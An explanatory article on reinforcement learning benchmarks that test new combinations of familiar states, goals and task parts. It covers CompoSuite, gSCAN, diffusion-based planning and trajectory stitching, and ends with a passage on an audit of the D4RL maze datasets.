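# Reinforcement learning benchmarks that test new combinations of familiar states and goals

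## Goals, training data and new combinations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. Each action changes the environment, and over many attempts the agent learns which actions lead to a good result. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed rules for training and testing. Most benchmarks mix several sources of difficulty. A robot arm that fails to put a red block in a drawer may have misread the camera image, lost its grip, or been unable to combine two things it can do separately. A smaller group of benchmarks tries to isolate this last cause by testing the agent on new combinations of parts it has already met in training.

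In these benchmarks, combinatorial generalisation means success on new combinations of elements that the agent encountered individually in training. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition and that some authors use it interchangeably with "compositional generalisation".

### A six-cell grid

A six-cell grid is enough to explain the terms. Cells A, B and C form the top row, with D, E and F directly below them. A door in front of the right-hand column stays shut throughout training, so the agent only moves among A, B, D and E.

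The state is the situation in which the agent acts, here the cell where it stands. An action is a move up, down, left or right. A trajectory is the ordered record of states and actions, such as "A, right, B, down, E". A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state.

After every action the agent receives a number, the reward. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

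G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A value function V(s) gives the return to expect from state s under a particular policy. A close relative, the action-value function Q(s, a), gives the return to expect after taking action a in state s, so an agent can act by choosing the action with the highest Q. Papers often call a learned function of either kind a critic.

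In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the task never changes. A goal-conditioned agent receives a desired state, the goal, along with its current state, and chooses actions to reach the goal. Its policy, π(a | s, g), therefore depends on both states. The reward can be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Discounting favours short routes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best achievable value starting from A is 1 when the goal is B, one move away, and 0.9 when the goal is E, two moves away.

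### Learning from trajectories

In online training the agent acts in the environment and learns from the trajectories it produces. In offline training it learns from a fixed set of trajectories recorded from another policy. Murphy points out that offline training is harder in that the agent cannot try actions missing from the recordings. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes goal-conditioned offline training as a way to acquire diverse behaviours from unlabelled data without rewards.

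The simplest offline method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. Recordings often come without goals, but goals are easy to add. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the programmer picks a state and its action from a trajectory, picks a later state from the same trajectory as the goal, and treats the action as the correct one for reaching that goal.

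Goal relabelling applies the same idea to reinforcement learning proper. If the agent sets out for B and ends up in D, the attempt fails, but it still demonstrates how to reach D. The training program therefore changes the recorded goal to D and the reward to 1. This helps a great deal when the reward would otherwise almost always be 0.

There are two basic ways to learn a value function from trajectories. Monte Carlo (MC) learning uses the outcome that actually followed. Once the trajectory has ended, the estimate for each state moves some way towards the observed return G:

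V(s) ← V(s) + η[G − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate, the size of the step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the observed return with the next reward r plus the agent's own estimate for the next state s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Monte Carlo estimates vary a lot from one trajectory to the next because each return depends on many random events. Temporal-difference learning can update after every step and is often more efficient, but its updates rely on its own estimates, and Murphy notes that these can diverge with neural networks.

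The difference between TD and MC learning matters when no single recorded trip connects a state to the goal. Suppose the recordings contain only one-move trips between neighbouring cells. For the goal E, a trip from B to E teaches a TD learner that B has value 1. A trip from A to B then moves the estimate for A towards 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although no recorded trip runs from A to E. Researchers call this joining of separate trips stitching. An MC learner that keeps its values in a table has no trajectory from A to E, so it has no return to learn from. It is an open question how much of this difference remains when a neural network replaces the table.

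### Marginal and joint support

The table below marks which pairs of start and goal the one-move recordings contain. It leaves out the trivial pairs, in which the start and goal are the same.

| Start | Goal A | Goal B | Goal D | Goal E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | seen | seen | empty |
| B | seen | – | empty | seen |
| D | seen | empty | – | seen |
| E | empty | seen | seen | – |

Every row and column has an entry, so the agent has started from each of the four cells and reached each as a goal. The marginal support of an element is the set of values it took in training, which is {A, B, D, E} for both the start and the goal. The joint support is the set of combinations that occurred in training, here eight of the twelve non-trivial pairs. The four empty entries are the diagonal trips.

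*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the same idea. It studies world models, which are learned predictors of how an action changes an environment, so the elements being combined are actions and the separate factors of a state, such as the position of a block. *AnyGoal* calls the set of all combinations of familiar values the combinatorial space, and the part of it outside the joint support the "combinatorial gap". A suitable test must stay inside the combinatorial space and include combinations from the gap.

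A test on an empty entry differs from the usual test in machine learning, which uses new examples from the same distribution as the training data. In the grid, the usual test would consist of more trips between neighbours. A test on an empty entry also differs from opening the door and sending the agent to C, a place it has never visited or had as a goal. C would add an entirely empty row and column to the table. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls the usual test in-distribution. It calls a test out-of-support when some inputs have zero probability in training, and out-of-combination in the special case where each component is familiar and only the pairing has zero probability.

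If a state-goal pair has zero probability in the training distribution, more data of the same kind will not help. Ghugare and colleagues show this with a world of five states and two data-collecting policies, neither of which ever goes from state 2 to state 4. Even an infinite number of recordings would not contain that pair, so guarantees that depend on drawing more samples from the training distribution do not cover it.

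In the grid, one agent might compare the row and column of the current cell with those of the goal and move to reduce the difference. Another might memorise the eight recorded pairs. Both would be perfect on the training data, but only the first could get from A to E, which is not one of the recorded pairs. Nam and colleagues note more generally that predictors which agree on the training support may disagree on new combinations, so training accuracy cannot distinguish the two kinds of agent.

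Success depends on structure that the data alone do not determine. Netanyahu and colleagues warn that without further assumptions, a new combination can be as hard as an unseen value. They prove that one assumption, low rank, makes the problem tractable. A table of numbers has rank one if each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. If the top row of such a table is 2, 4 and the bottom row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6, but without the assumption it could be any number. Their theorem extends this reasoning to learned functions and bounds the test error by a fixed multiple of the training error. The bound holds if the training error is small, the training data cover enough of the table, and the familiar part is varied enough to determine the structure.

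An ordinary learning method is not guaranteed to pick up such structure. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, observe that goal-conditioned behavioural cloning can do well on its training tasks but may still fail on new pairs of state and goal. A benchmark that leaves some pairs out of the training data measures whether a given method can handle them.

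### Friction and gravity

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the elements are physical constants rather than starts and goals. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice on the test tasks beforehand. In training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a chart with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training settings form two sides of a square.

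| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | a setting from training |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | new combination of familiar values |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | new combination of familiar values |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | extrapolation: friction below the training range |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | extrapolation: both above the training range |

If even one value is unfamiliar, the test no longer measures recombination alone. At (0.2, 0.5) the gravity is familiar but the friction is not, so a failure could come entirely from the friction, in which case it would not be evidence about recombination. The example is also a severe test because, as Kirk and colleagues note, friction and gravity never vary together in training, so the agent gets no evidence that they can, and the test would be easier if they sometimes did.

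Kirk and colleagues also define the region of new combinations as the convex hull of the training settings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. This does not quite fit their own numbers, because the hull of two sides of a square is a triangle, and both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) fall outside it. The full square, which contains every pairing of a familiar friction with a familiar gravity, gives the classification they intend and is also what the definition by marginal support requires.

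When an object slides to a halt on a flat floor, its deceleration is the friction coefficient multiplied by gravity. In training, this product ranges from 0.5 to 1. When both constants are 0.5, the product is 0.25, so objects slide further than they did in training, even though each constant is familiar. When both are 0.8, the product is 0.64, which is within the training range. Whether a test contains only familiar elements therefore depends on which elements the designer lists, and a list of simulator settings may not cover everything the agent has to deal with.

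### Recombining parts and handling more of them

Kirk and colleagues borrow two terms from the study of language. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, and productivity is the ability to go beyond the length seen in training. An agent that has learned to stack blocks shows systematicity if it can build new configurations, and productivity if it can stack more blocks than it did in training.

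Recent work uses "combinatorial" or "compositional" for both new combinations of familiar elements and larger problems. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) presents combinatorial generalisation as a key challenge and pursues generalisation to new states, new goals and larger problems at once. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) separates new pairings of an object's position and colour from changes in the number of objects. Its method handles added objects to some extent, but its success declines as their number grows. This decline is evidence about productivity and doesn't show that the method fails to pair familiar positions with familiar colours.

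New pairs and longer trips are easy to confuse in practice, and the grid described so far does not separate them. Every recorded trip takes one move and every diagonal trip takes two, so if an agent fails to get from A to E, the cause may be the new pair or the greater length. A better design would add recordings of two-move trips between A and E in both directions, but still withhold those between B and D. The trip from B to D would then be new as a pair but familiar in length.

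### The generalisation gap

Researchers usually summarise such a test with the generalisation gap, performance on the training tasks minus performance on the held-out tasks. Kirk and colleagues define it with the expected return. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, use the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task. An agent that succeeds on 95% of neighbouring trips and 60% of diagonal ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

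The gap between training and test scores can be small even when an agent fails. An agent that walks into the wall whatever the goal scores 0% in both training and the test, so its gap is as small as that of an agent that has mastered both. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap only in addition to the test score. For instance, it can help a user choose between two methods with similar test scores when they want assurance that performance will not drop after training.

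The other weakness is that a harder test produces a gap even when the agent has no trouble recombining. Suppose an agent knows the right move for every pair in the grid, but one move in ten goes wrong and ends the trip. It completes 90% of one-move trips and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of two-move trips. Unreliable movement causes the whole nine-point gap. Training a second agent on all twelve pairs can reveal this. If the second agent shows the same drop, the missing pairs did not cause it. An easier test can hide a real failure.

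### Environment complexity

Unreliable movement is one example of environment complexity, meaning difficulty that comes from perception, dynamics, control or exploration rather than from the novelty of a combination. Environment complexity is the main obstacle to interpreting results on these benchmarks. When an agent does well on familiar tasks and badly on new combinations, it may be unable to recombine what it knows, or the new combination may have produced an unusual camera image, a faster slide across the floor or a longer trip with more chances to slip, or both.

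Bortkiewicz and colleagues designed their benchmark, in which an agent carries boxes around a grid, to keep these influences small. States and actions are discrete, so the researchers can determine exactly whether the agent has visited a state before. But even when the start and goal are familiar, the route between them may pass through states that never occurred in training. The researchers warn that a test with such a route confuses the ability to stitch with robustness to unfamiliar input. Kirk and colleagues also advise using visually simple environments to study non-visual generalisation. They want designers to control the factors that vary, because randomly generated levels make it hard to establish that a combination is new.

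Bortkiewicz and colleagues name their reliance on a simple grid as a key limitation, but they justify it because stitching is difficult to verify in richer domains. A world small enough to check completely is far from the tasks people want agents to do, which involve robots and cameras, but in a more realistic world the other explanations for failure become possible again.

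## Withholding combinations of objects and task parts

To withhold a combination, a benchmark designer must be able to choose its elements separately. This is impossible in many reinforcement learning benchmarks because a program generates each level from a random seed, a single number that fixes all the random choices at once. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, works this way. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed levels and test it on the full range of levels. Kirk and colleagues found seed-based generation in 21 of the 55 environments they surveyed.

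A designer who can choose only the seeds can vary the number of training levels and little else. If an agent fails on a level with both a wide gap and a moving enemy, someone would have to label the generated levels or analyse the generator to find out whether the two ever occurred together in training. A low test score on Procgen shows that the agent did not generalise from its training levels, without identifying which kinds of variation it failed to generalise over.

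Kirk and colleagues recommend still using generated levels, which are often the only practical source of variety. The researcher should control the factors under study and let the program fill in the other details. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, a program generates the layouts but the researcher sets the visual features. MiniHack, a toolkit for building grid worlds, has a description language that lets a researcher specify as much of a level as the experiment needs and leave the rest to the generator.

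### Factorial splits

Designers who control the factors can lay out all tasks in a table with one cell for each combination. In a factorial split, they train the agent on some cells and test it on the others. With four robots and four objects, for instance, the table has 16 cells. Every robot and every object must appear in at least one training cell, or the test would include an unfamiliar robot or object.

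When tasks combine three or more factors, some test tasks are newer than others. A test task may be new as a whole even though each pair of its elements occurred together in some training task. It may also contain a pair that never occurred together in training, which gives the agent less relevant experience to draw on. Two splits of the same table can therefore differ greatly in difficulty even if both meet the definition of combinatorial generalisation.

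### CompoSuite

The largest example is *CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of simulated robot arms. Each task combines one element from each of four factors. Each factor has four elements, so there are 256 tasks.

| Factor | Elements | What changes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3 | size, arrangement of joints, limits on position and torque |
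| Object | box, hollow box, plate, dumbbell | where and from which direction the gripper can take hold |
| Obstacle | none, wall before the object, doorway before the object, wall before the goal | which part of the space is blocked |
| Objective | pick and place, push, put on a shelf, drop in a trash can | the sequence of steps |

The agent receives numbers instead of images, describing the robot's joints and gripper and the positions of the object, obstacle and goal. These numbers do not include the object's shape, and the wall and the doorway have the same position although they block opposite regions. Extra inputs therefore identify the four elements of the task. The reward rises in stages as the arm reaches the object, grasps it, lifts it and approaches the goal, so that exploration does not dominate the results.

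Mendez and colleagues compared three agent designs, all trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method. The single-task design used a separate network for each task, while the multi-task design used one network for all the training tasks. The modular design had a small network, or module, for each of the 16 elements. For each task, the program chained the four relevant modules in the order obstacle, object, objective, robot. The modular and multi-task designs had the same total number of parameters.

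In a uniform split, the researchers draw the training tasks at random. In a restricted split, one element appears in exactly one training task, and the test uses other tasks with that element. They also tried a smaller version of the benchmark with only the 64 tasks for the IIWA arm. The table shows success on the held-out tasks without any practice on them.

| Training tasks | Multi-task network | Modular network |
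|---|---|---|
| 224 of 256, uniform | 41% | 88% |
| 56 of 256, uniform | 18% | 8% |
| 32 of the 64 IIWA tasks | 49% | 12% |
| 56, only one of them pick-and-place | 9% | 1% |

The modular network's 88% success on held-out tasks was no worse than its success on the training tasks, which was roughly twice the 40% that single-task agents achieved. But it had trained on 224 of the 256 tasks. Any two elements from different factors appear together in 16 tasks, and a random draw of 224 includes 14 of these on average. Almost every held-out task then differs from many training tasks in only one element. With 56 training tasks, each pair appears together in three or four on average, and the modular network's test success fell to 8%, although its training success was still slightly above the single-task level.

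The likely reason is that a module learns only from tasks that contain its element. With 56 training tasks, each module trains on about 14. Mendez and colleagues give this explanation for the modular network's weak result on the IIWA tasks, where each object module trains on about eight. The multi-task network shares all its parameters between tasks, which helped when data were scarce but apparently limited it when there were many different tasks to learn.

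An agent might pass such a test without combining anything, by reusing its behaviour from a similar training task. For each test task on which an agent had some success, Mendez and colleagues looked at the training tasks that differed from it in one element and found the one whose policy worked best on the test task. If the agents were simply reusing these policies, their success rates should rise and fall with those of the policies. But the policies' success explained only 19% of the variation in the agent's success for the multi-task network and 3% for the modular one. This is evidence against simple reuse, though it doesn't show what the networks did instead.

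The researchers also gave the agents false information about one element of the task. Naming the wrong robot, object or objective lowered performance substantially. Naming the wrong obstacle made much less difference, especially to the multi-task network, which had learned a policy that largely ignored the obstacle. If a new task differs from a training task only in its obstacle, a high score on it is therefore little evidence that such an agent can recombine familiar elements.

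In the restricted split, the multi-task network's few successes depended mostly on the robot arm. It solved 30% of the held-out pick-and-place tasks that used the same arm as the one pick-and-place task in training, but only 3% of those that used another arm. The object and the obstacle mattered much less. For each, the network solved 14% of the tasks thatShared it with that training task and 8% of those that didn't.

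*A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) divides the same table differently, using 240 tasks for training and holding out all 16 that combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object. Its test set is half the size of the 32-task uniform test set, but every task in it contains a pair that never occurred in training.

### Training on recorded data

In online training, a weak result on new combinations may reflect poor exploration. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, ruled this out by recording one million transitions, or single steps, for every CompoSuite task. They did this four times with agents of different quality, for a total of about one billion transitions. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) builds on this benchmark and its data.

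The expert recordings come from an agent trained to 90% success on every task, and the medium recordings come from one trained to 30%. The warmstart recordings come from separate agents early in training, and about 1% of their trajectories are successful. A fourth set, medium-replay, contains the experience an agent collected while training to 30% success.

Hussing and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that learns action values from the recorded rewards. Each method used either an ordinary network or a modular one. Each cell below gives success on the training tasks, then on the held-out tasks.

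| Training data | Cloning | IQL | Modular cloning | Modular IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 tasks, expert | 87% → 73% | 65% → 68% | 97% → 88% | 90% → 86% |
| 224 tasks, medium | 24% → 21% | 30% → 24% | 28% → 22% | 47% → 38% |
| 76 expert and 148 warmstart tasks | 29% → 7% | 18% → 7% | 35% → 17% | 30% → 18% |
| 56 expert tasks, one with the IIWA arm | 95% → 2% | 70% → 3% | 98% → 11% | 95% → 18% |
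| 56 expert tasks, one with the hollow box | 92% → 8% | 69% → 11% | 97% → 25% | 97% → 14% |

With expert data for 224 tasks, the generalisation gap is at most 14 percentage points, and even an ordinary network trained by cloning solves 73% of the new tasks. In the two restricted splits, the gap ranges from 58 to 93 points. With medium-replay data, both forms of cloning score 0% on training and test tasks, while both forms of IQL reach about 9% on new tasks. The gap is close to zero with this data only because the agents learn so little.

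The mixture of expert and warmstart data tests whether an agent can transfer skill from tasks with expert data to tasks with only warmstart data. The 76 expert tasks contain all 16 elements in equal proportions, so an agent that learned what each element contributes could in principle solve the other tasks too. An agent that matched the expert on those 76 tasks but failed on nearly all the others would score about 31% on the 224 training tasks. The four agents scored between 18% and 35%, which suggests little transfer to the other 148. On wholly new tasks, the modular agents scored 17% and 18%, compared with 7% for the ordinary ones.

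Hussing and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot extract the compositional structure of the tasks. This conclusion fits the results on the mixed and restricted splits better than those on the uniform expert split, where modular cloning reached 88%. The modular agents also have an advantage, because the designer specifies which inputs belong to the robot, object, obstacle and goal and provides a module for each. Their scores measure how well an agent can use a decomposition it is given, which is easier than finding one.

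### Language commands in a grid

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) had earlier applied the same idea to a world with simple movement. In its benchmark, gSCAN, a model receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and a description of a six-by-six grid with objects that vary in colour, shape and size. The model must output the full sequence of actions, and a single wrong action counts as failure.

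gSCAN trains models by supervised learning on more than 300,000 demonstrations, so there is no reward and no exploration. Most of its tests use one shared training set, from which the designers removed several kinds of example. The baseline was a neural network that reads the command and the grid and produces the actions one by one. The researchers also tried GECA, a method that creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts.

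| Split | Missing from training | Baseline | With GECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing systematic | 98% | 88% |
| B | yellow squares named by their colour | 55% | 35% |
| C | red squares as targets | 24% | 79% |
| D | targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| E | circles of size 2 called "small" | 35% | 33% |
| F | pushing squares of size 3 | 93% | 86% |
| H | pulling "while spinning" | 23% | 12% |

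The parts of the withheld combinations appeared in training in other combinations. In split H, the training set contained 66,229 examples of spinning and 68,700 of pulling, but none that combined the two. Split G instead tests learning from few examples, and the baseline reached only 5% accuracy after 50 demonstrations of the adverb "cautiously". Split I tests productivity, and a model trained on sequences of up to 15 actions got 2% of longer ones right.

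The differences between the splits are more informative than the average. In split F, the model has to infer that a large square is heavy and needs two pushes per cell. Its training data included 7,656 examples of pulling such squares, which also takes two actions per cell, and examples of pushing other heavy objects, so it could reuse a familiar pattern of actions. Reaching targets to the south-west requires an arrangement of turns that never occurred in training. The baseline attended to the correct cell and reached the right row or column 63% of the time, but it usually walked all the way west or south and never made the remaining turn.

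Scores should be compared with guessing. In split E, when the command included a colour, the baseline chose correctly 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because the grid then contained only two circles of that colour. The model had apparently learned the colour and shape and was guessing the size. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. In split B, the average was 55%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 39 percentage points, so the average is not a reliable measure of the model's ability.

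A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, got strong results on most of the splits with a general-purpose Transformer, a network in which the words of the command and the objects in the grid can directly influence each other's representations. It did better than methods designed specifically for such problems, so the early failures were partly due to the architecture used. Qiu and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors came from difficulty combining parts of the language, regardless of what the grid contained. They also added harder commands about relations between objects.

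### New combinations within a state

In CompoSuite, the combination defines a task and stays fixed throughout an attempt. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) studies combinations of objects that surround the agent in a single state. In its driving experiment, the agent steers a car through a roundabout with four other vehicles, which are all cars or all bicycles during training and a mixture of the two during testing.

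They argue that methods based on value functions are poorly suited to this problem. A network can assign almost any value to a state outside the joint support, and the agent then acts on the error. In their tests, conservative Q-learning, an offline method, predicted similar values for familiar and mixed traffic, regardless of the return that followed in mixed traffic. More exploration would not help, because the training environment never produces mixed traffic.

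Their alternative is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, in this case short plans of future states and actions, in many small steps. The model learns from successful trajectories and receives the type of each surrounding vehicle as a separate input. It carries out the first action of its plan, then plans again. Duan and colleagues prove that an idealised model of this kind gives some probability to new combinations if all valid states lie on a flat surface within the larger space of possible states. They acknowledge that the trained model may not meet these assumptions, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

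In mixed traffic, the diffusion model crashed 20 times on average, compared with 36 for PPO and 38 for behavioural cloning. Its average reward was 8.8, compared with 8.2 for PPO and 7.5 for cloning. The diffusion model was about 180 times as large as the cloning network, but size was not the reason for the difference, because a cloning network of similar size had 37 crashes. The cloning results also weaken the explanation based on value functions, since behavioural cloning has no value function and crashed about as often as PPO.

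The second environment was a version of the game StarCraft in which small teams fight each other. Duan and colleagues trained agents on teams with a single type of unit and tested them on random mixtures of three types. They also trained agents on random teams and tested them on single-type teams, but random teams sometimes have only one type, so that test contains no strictly new combinations. They mainly compared the diffusion model with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. The diffusion model controlled one unit and MAPPO controlled its teammates.

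| Success on mixed teams | Three per side | Five per side |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, trained on mixed teams | 58% | 64% |
| MAPPO, trained on uniform teams | 42% | 26% |
| One unit controlled by diffusion, trained on uniform teams | 49% | 32% |
| One unit controlled by cloning, trained on uniform teams | 40% | 28% |

The first two rows compare agents on the same test after different training, so the differences of 16 and 38 percentage points come from the training data. Mixed teams may be harder to play with, but this affects both agents. The benefit of the diffusion model is smaller and less certain. It raised the score by six points over MAPPO with five units per side, where the two scores had standard errors of four and five points, and gave no improvement with two per side. Duan and colleagues point out that two-unit teams allow few combinations, and that once one unit dies, the survivor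 faces a familiar situation.

Without the separate input that names the unit types, the diffusion model's success with three units per side fell from 49% to 28%. In a maze, the researchers instead gave the model three waypoints for its path to pass through. It followed new combinations of waypoints, while a version without them failed on unfamiliar pairs of start and end points. But the waypoints supply part of the solution, so the maze result shows that the model can carry out a new combination once someone has specified it.

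### Difficulty and unfamiliar motions

A factorial split keeps the listed elements familiar, but the new combinations may still be harder than the old ones. In the roundabout, for example, cars travel at speeds of 23 to 25 and bicycles at 4, so mixed traffic contains differences in speed that traffic with only one kind of vehicle never has. A driver could know how to handle each kind of vehicle and still find the mixture harder.

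The StarCraft comparison suggests training another agent on the withheld cells to see how well it does there. The CompoSuite data allow a rough version of this check. Modular cloning solved 97% of the 224 expert training tasks, about 56 of which used the IIWA arm. Even if every failure was on an IIWA task, it solved about 88% of those tasks. In the restricted split, the same method solved 11% of the held-out IIWA tasks. Since IIWA tasks can be learned from expert data, their difficulty alone cannot explain the drop.

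Besides changing the combinations, the restricted split reduces the number of training tasks from 224 to 56. In the online experiments, the same reduction with no element restricted lowered the modular network's score from 88% to 8%. A fair comparison needs two training sets of equal size that differ only in how often the chosen element appears.

New combinations can also require new motions. A gripper can pick up CompoSuite's box from above, but it must grip the upright dumbbell from the side. If the only IIWA task in training involves the box, the agent has no data on that arm reaching sideways. It has data on other arms doing so, but their joints differ in size and arrangement, so the same grasp requires different joint angles. As with friction and gravity, two familiar elements produce an unfamiliar situation. The agent may know which grasp the dumbbell needs but fail to control the arm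 in a position the arm has never been in.

Training another agent on the withheld tasks does not separate these two causes, because that agent experiences both the combination and the motion. Separating them requires a test in which the agent has already visited every state it needs to pass through. In CompoSuite, a state consists of 93 numbers, most of them continuous, so an arm almost never returns to exactly the same state.

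## States and goals never seen together in one trajectory

An agent's training data may cover every part of a route through a maze even if no single trajectory covers the whole route. A test can then pair a start and a goal that each appear in the data, but never in the same trajectory, without requiring the agent to go anywhere new. Ghugare and colleagues therefore argue that stitching, the joining of partial trajectories, is a form of combinatorial generalisation, in which the state and goal are familiar but their pairing is new.

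They wanted to settle a dispute over whether outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning can stitch. This approach extends goal-conditioned behavioural cloning to other kinds of outcome, such as an amount of reward. Decision Transformer (DT) uses a Transformer that takes a short history of states, actions and outcomes as input, while RvS uses an ordinary fully connected network that takes only the current state and the goal. The DT paper had reported that DT could stitch, but other researchers had constructed a case where such methods could not. RvS had also outperformed TD methods on several standard benchmarks.

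### Three abilities with one name

Part of the confusion came from the word "stitching", which researchers used for the ability to prefer a short route that is rare in the data over a longer one that is common. TD methods can do this with relatively little data because pieces of other trajectories serve as further examples of the short route.

They also used it for the ability to evaluate a policy unlike the ones that collected the data and to improve that policy over several rounds. Q-learning, a TD method that updates towards the best next action, has this ability, but SARSA, which updates towards the next action the policy takes, does not.

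Ghugare and colleagues formalise only the ability to find a path between two states that never appear in the same trajectory. Q-learning and SARSA both have this ability.

### Two ways to draw a goal

The definition assumes that several policies collected the data. Each policy β_h belongs to a context h, such as a particular user, instruction or destination. The context stays the same throughout each trajectory, and the data do not include it.

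Now suppose that a programmer pools all the trajectories and trains a single policy to imitate them without any goal. In each state, the pooled policy takes every action as often as the data contain it:

β(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) β_h(a | s)

Here p(h | s) is the share of visits to state s that came from context h. A classical theorem guarantees that the pooled policy visits each state as often, overall, as the original policies did. But its trips can differ from theirs. The pooled policy in effect draws a new context at every step, so it can begin a trip like one policy and finish it like another.

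A goal is a state from later in a trip, with nearby states more likely than distant ones. The probability of drawing goal g after state s is

p₊(g | s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = g | s₀ = s)

The training distribution applies this formula to each original policy separately, so the goal always comes from the same trajectory as the state. The test distribution applies it to the pooled policy. If f(s, g) measures how well the agent gets from s to g, for example its success rate, then Ghugare and colleagues define combinatorial generalisation as

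E_test[f(s, g)] − E_train[f(s, g)]

A value near zero means the agent handles both distributions about equally well, and a negative value means it does worse on the test distribution. The usual generalisation gap has the opposite sign. The test distribution also includes many pairs from the training data, so this average understates a failure that affects only the new pairs. Ghugare and colleagues avoid this by testing only new pairs.

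### The five-state example

Their example has five states and two actions, "right" and "up". States 4 and 5 are final, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there. One policy starts in state 2 and always goes up, through 3 to 5. The other starts in state 1 and always goes right, through 3 to 4. Each supplies half the trajectories:

- 2 → up → 3 → up → 5
- 1 → right → 3 → right → 4

The training data includes state 2 as a state and state 4 as a goal, but never in the same trajectory. The pair (2, 4) therefore has probability zero in the training distribution, no matter how many trajectories are collected from the two policies.

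The pooled policy does make the trip. Only the upward policy ever visits state 2, so the pooled policy goes up from there and arrives in state 3. Half the recorded visits to state 3 continue upwards and half continue right, so it goes right half the time and reaches state 4. Since it then stays in state 4, the probability of drawing 4 as a goal after 2 is

p₊(4 | 2) = (1 − γ)(γ²/2 + γ³/2 + …) = γ²/2

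With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.41. (The published proof also multiplies by the frequency of state 2 and seems to contain a slip in the final step, but the result is above zero either way.)

A TD method can find the path from the same recordings. Suppose the goal is state 4, entering it gives a reward of 1, and the agent keeps its action values in a table:

1. The step from 3 to 4 gives the action "right" in state 3 a value of 1.
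2. The step from 3 to 5 gives "up" in state 3 a value of 0, because state 5 is a dead end.
3. The step from 2 to 3 earns no reward itself, but the best action in state 3 is worth 1. "Up" in state 2 therefore gets the value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

In the last step, the program applies goal 4 to a transition from a trajectory that ended in state 5. It can do this because the reward depends only on whether the next state is the goal. The update uses the value of state 3 and doesn't depend on how that trajectory continued. SARSA would average the values of the two actions in state 3 and get 0.45, which is still enough to show that going up can lead to the goal.

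Imitation has no such step. The two trajectories yield six training examples, each a (state, goal) pair with its correct action. The action is "right" for (1, 3), (1, 4) and (3, 4), and "up" for (2, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 5). At least two rules fit all six. The first goes right from state 1 and up from state 2, and uses the goal only in state 3. The second goes right for goal 4 and up for goal 5, and uses the state only when the goal is 3. For the missing pair (2, 4), the first rule gives "up", which is correct, and the second gives "right". Both rules have zero training loss, and nothing guarantees that a network will learn the first, so its output for this pair depends on accidental regularities in the data and on the network's own tendencies.

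Lawson and colleagues write that, in worlds with finitely many states, Monte Carlo objectives learn a mixture of the separate policies' futures, while TD learning recovers the future of the pooled policy. In the five-state world, Monte Carlo learning gives the pair (2, 4) a probability of zero, and TD learning gives it γ²/2.

The two trips share state 3 as a waypoint, so Bortkiewicz and colleagues would call this exact stitching. In what they call generalised stitching, the trajectories have no state in common.

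### An audit of the D4RL mazes

The maze datasets in D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded data for offline training, were meant to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues compared the start-goal pairs used in the tests with the recordings and found that most were already in the training distribution. The policy that collected the data had travelled from a starting region to one of several goal regions, and the tests drew their starts and goals from similar regions. An agent could therefore score well without stitching, which may explain the strong results of RvS.

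Ghugare and colleagues recorded new data in the same mazes, which come in three sizes (umaze, medium and large). They divided each maze into regions and gave each region its own data-collecting policy, which travelled between random points without leaving the region. Neighbouring regions overlap slightly, by one block of the maze, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025). At test time, the start lies in one region and the goal in another. Each task uses between two and six such pairs.

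In the original umaze data, the agent always moved right along the top row, so a policy could learn the direction from the agent's location and ignore the goal. Random starts and goals also removed this shortcut, because the agent in the new data moves both ways along that row.

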